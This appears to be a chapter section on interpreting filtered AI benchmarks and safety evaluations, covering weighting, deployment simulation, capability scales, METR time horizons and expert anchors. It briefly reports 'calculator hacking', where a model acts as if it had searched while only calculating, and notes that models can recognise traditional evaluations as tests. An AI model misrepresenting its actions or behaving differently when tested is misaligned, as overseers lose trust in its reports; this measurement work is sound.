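A developer can learn something about a search's coverage by testing it on a model known to misbehave. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom reliably separates ordinary models from ones that researchers deliberately misaligned. If a search finds such planted behaviour nine times out of ten, a failure to find similar behaviour in a new model is meaningful evidence that the model lacks it. The search gives weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody thought to plant, because that behaviour may appear only in situations the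 auditor never creates.

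## Ways to recover an absolute figure

To get an absolute figure, a builder has to tie the score to something outside the filtered set, such as the original candidate pool, a sample of real use, the results of other tests, or human performance.

### Weighting the items

The easiest method works only if the builder plans for it before discarding any items. The builder keeps a random share of the items the adversary solves, discards the rest, and records how large the share was.

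Suppose model A solves 700 of the 1,000 items in a pool. The benchmark builder keeps all 300 failures and draws 70 of the 700 solved items at random. A's raw score on the benchmark is 70 out of 370, or 19%. To recover A's score on the full pool, the builder counts each of the 70 solved items ten times, since each stands for ten, and counts each failure once. This gives 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

In general, an item that had a probability π of staying in the test gets a weight of 1/π. The estimated pool score is:

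(total weight of the items the model gets right) / (total weight of all the items)

The weights depend only on how the builder chose the items, so the same weights work for every model. The table adds two invented models, B and C, and a fresh run of A. As in the earlier example, A gets some items right only half the time.

| Model | Right, of the 70 solved items | Right, of the 300 failures | Raw score | Weighted score |
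|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded answers | 70 | 0 | 19% | 70% |
| A, fresh run | 65 | 50 | 31% | 70% |
| B | 42 | 120 | 44% | 54% |
| C | 63 | 60 | 33% | 69% |

On the fresh run, A loses some of the items it had solved by luck and gains some it had failed by bad luck. These effects cancel once the weights are applied, so A still scores 70%. The weights also correct the ranking of B and C. B leads by 11 points on the raw score because it solves more of A's failures, but C is 15 points better on the pool.

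B's estimate is less precise than one from a plain random sample because it depends heavily on which 70 solved items the builder happened to draw. Its standard error is about four points, compared with about two for a plain random sample of 370 items from the pool. If the builder had kept only seven solved items and counted each a hundred times, the standard error would be about 13 points.

If the builder discards all 700 solved items, weighting cannot make up for their absence, because their inclusion probability π is zero. If B solved 120 of the 300 failures, its score on the full pool could be anywhere from 12% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 700 it would have solved. Readers cannot calculate this range unless the builder published the number of discarded items.

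The SMART filter came close to meeting the requirement because it kept a random 10% of the items that all seven of its models found easy. Counting each of those items ten times would account for the easy items it dropped. But the filter also removed all items of some other kinds, and weighting cannot account for those. Adversarially written benchmarks are harder to correct, because even if the builder saved every failed attempt, the pool would contain only what the writers thought of trying.

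Even a perfect correction recovers only the score on the pool. If the pool was a poor sample of the task, the weighted score is also a poor measure of performance on the task.

### Sampling from real use

For questions about behaviour, a developer can use the conversations people actually have with its models instead of inventing a pool of prompts. In its March 2026 safety report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI published results on its Production Benchmarks, which are challenging prompts built around its earlier models' failures, and separately estimated how often the model would break each content policy in ordinary traffic. For example, it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, even without the other safeguards around the model.

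*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, later reported how often violations occurred once GPT-5.4 was in use. The table compares the three sets of figures, converted to violation rates, with GPT-5.2 first and GPT-5.4 second in each cell.

| Category | Challenging prompts | Estimate for ordinary traffic, per 100,000 | Measured in use, per 100,000 |
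|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 55.9 → 46.6 | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 27.1 → 20.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 59.5 → 47.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 10.8 → 13.3 | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 19.8 → 22.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 12.6 → 10.1 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
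| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 3.6 → 2.7 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Failure rates on the challenging prompts don't indicate how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21% of these prompts, but in only about 0.06% of real responses. No single correction factor would work for every category, because the rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. Ranking the categories by their rates on challenging prompts would put violence second, although in real use it was far less common than sexual content or hate.

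In the first four rows, the challenging prompts, which were built from failures, correctly indicated that the real rates would rise, while the traffic estimates indicated a fall. The traffic estimates were still much closer to the real rates in absolute terms.

That success may be partly luck. The only changes on challenging prompts that OpenAI called statistically significant were improvements in non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported new results for the older models on the challenging prompts. GPT-5.2's violation rate rose from 2.1% to 7.3% on hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% on sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.4's rates had not changed, so it now looked better than GPT-5.2 in both categories, and the challenging prompts indicated the wrong direction of change. OpenAI explains that it always tests the latest version of each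 older model and that results vary somewhat.

The last two columns are not perfectly comparable either. They give different rates for GPT-5.2 in most categories, which suggests that OpenAI's measurements changed between the two publications.

### Dividing the result by ten

OpenAI uses a cruder correction in its fairness test. In each conversation, the user gives a name more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and asks for something such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the responses for harmful stereotypes that differ with the name. OpenAI chose the more than 600 prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them. It describes them as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten. GPT-5.4's published figure is 0.0088, so its result before the division was 0.088.

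Dividing every result by ten doesn't change the ranking, and it probably brings the level closer to the truth. But it is right only if every model shows ten times as much bias on these prompts as in ordinary use. If a new model were biased only on prompts like these, and they made up 1% of its traffic, the correct divisor would be 100, while for a model that was equally biased everywhere it would be 1. The ratios in the content table ranged from 60 to 1,200 for one model, so there is little reason to trust a single round number unless OpenAI checks it against real traffic for each new model.

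### Simulating a release

OpenAI's estimates for ordinary traffic come from a method it calls deployment simulation, which works as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, stripped of identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.
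4. Treat the share of bad replies as a forecast, and compare it with the real rate after release.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

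One of the largest errors was for "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.4 uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The users' messages were then the right ones, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than predict what users will ask next year.

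OpenAI was testing its own method, but it registered its predictions in advance and reported one that failed. It had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. On average, it was not. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse in most of the others. The forecasts in this comparison come from an improved version of the simulation, which OpenAI finished after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

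The improved simulation and the challenging prompts each predicted the direction of change correctly for seven of the nine content categories. Over three releases, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

The simulation also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

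The method has two limits that better engineering will not remove. The sample represents past users, who may behave differently once a more capable model or a new tool is available, and outsiders do not have access to the conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Rare behaviour is harder to measure. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to correct for the bias.

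Suppose 1% of conversations concern weapons. An evaluator samples 50,000 weapons conversations and 50,000 others, and finds 40 bad replies in the first group and none in the second. The rate in the first group is 80 in 100,000, but that group makes up 1% of traffic, so the estimate for all traffic is 8 in a million. A plain sample of 100,000 conversations would have had only a 55% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

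But if an evaluator finds nothing in 50,000 other conversations, the rate among such conversations could still be up to about 60 in a million, several times the whole estimate. Oversampling therefore helps only when the evaluator already knows where to look for the danger.

### A common scale for models and tests

A developer without access to real traffic might try to interpret a score by comparing it with results on other tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, based on 1,324 published scores. Their method resembles item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single items. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is:

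1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 2, it scores 73% if its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is half a unit below. The computer finds the values that best reproduce all the published scores together. This lets us compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take.

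This corrects part of the distortion that filtering causes. A filtered benchmark is assigned a higher difficulty, so a low score on it counts less against a model. The bias against the adversary and its relatives remains, because the formula has no term for shared mistakes. Their low scores on that benchmark slightly reduce their estimated capability, though their results on other tests limit the effect.

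The scale is still relative. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the data cannot fix a zero point. The size of a unit is arbitrary for a similar reason. Ho and colleagues settle both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. WinoGrande introduced AFLite, so the zero of the scale is the difficulty of a filtered test. This choice doesn't affect comparisons, but a capability of zero has no absolute meaning.

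Ho and colleagues say that GPT-5's capability of about 2.6 is not informative alone, and they suggest comparing scores with those of familiar models. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This comparison may help someone who has used all three models, but it does not show which tasks a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

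New benchmarks tend to look harder on this scale than they are. When every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where very different difficulties fit them almost equally well. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 2% on a new benchmark. If the slope is 4, the difficulty is about 3.5. If the slope is 1, it is about 6.4. Only models that do well on the benchmark can show which estimate is right, and at first there are none. Ho and colleagues therefore think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The same problem arises when a builder filters a benchmark until current models score near zero.

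A single number per model also hides specialisation. Claude models scored higher than predicted on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. An average could likewise hide unusual skill in one dangerous subject.

### Human working time as an anchor

Such a scale has an absolute meaning only if it is connected to a quantity that does not depend on models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time people need to complete a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give as one reason that benchmark builders often select tasks that current models do poorly on compared with people, which biases the comparison with human performance, and name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

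They collected 170 tasks, most of them in software, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them against the clock. The shortest took people a few seconds and the longest took hours. Each model then attempted every task about eight times. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is:

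1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the model's horizon and *β* measures how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model has a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

Each task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes humans, so it does not depend on how models perform. But using human times does not correct for a filtered task set. If METR removed the tasks that o3 solved, o3 would score lower on tasks of every length and its horizon would shrink, even though the human times were all correct. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so selecting easier or harder ones changes every model's horizon. They therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon.

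The result also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model with a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times might have a horizon of a few minutes based on the maintainers' times. METR also uses times only from successful attempts, and nearly half the attempts on the longer tasks failed, so the times may understate how long a typical professional would need.

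Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They also cite earlier work outside software that found a weak relation between human time and model success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

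To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot, and its suite is now running short of tasks that are too hard. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

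In November 2026, METR reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. One of these required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a time horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, so the human anchor may be weakest for the most capable models.

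Money can also serve as an anchor. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. On a public contest to train a small language model faster, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human figures are based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates, and METR calls them very uncertain.

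### What suits dangerous capabilities

Sampling from real use is the best method for measuring common behaviour, but it is close to useless for a dangerous capability. Ordinary traffic contains few serious attempts to build a weapon, and the people making them may hide their purpose. And a developer needs to know what a model could do for an attacker before any attacker uses it. The common scale also fails for dangerous capabilities, because a capability threshold is absolute and a general ranking may miss a special skill.

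An outside anchor, usually the performance of human experts on the same items, can provide an absolute figure. OpenAI uses several in its biological tests of GPT-5.4. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory instructions, OpenAI reports that every model scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%. On TroubleshootingBench, it uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. On a test of knowledge that is hard to find in print, the consensus score is 80%, and GPT-5.4 scores above it if refusals count as successes and below it if they do not.

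A median expert, an 80th-percentile expert and a group consensus are different standards, so "expert level" means little until the developer says which one it used. The developer should also choose the standard before seeing the model's score.

If the developer has to filter the items to keep the test hard, it can combine the anchor with weighting. In the earlier example of 1,000 practice problems, filtering made an expert look far better than model A. If the developer had kept 70 of the solved problems at random and weighted them, the scores would have returned to about 70% for the model and 60% for the expert. Keeping those 70 problems takes almost no effort, and a developer can report the weighted scores without publishing any of the hazardous items.

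Expert scores are still a proxy for how much a model would help someone carry out the whole project. Nobody can time a group of experts building a biological weapon, so the scores cover separate skills, and the developer has to judge how those skills combine.
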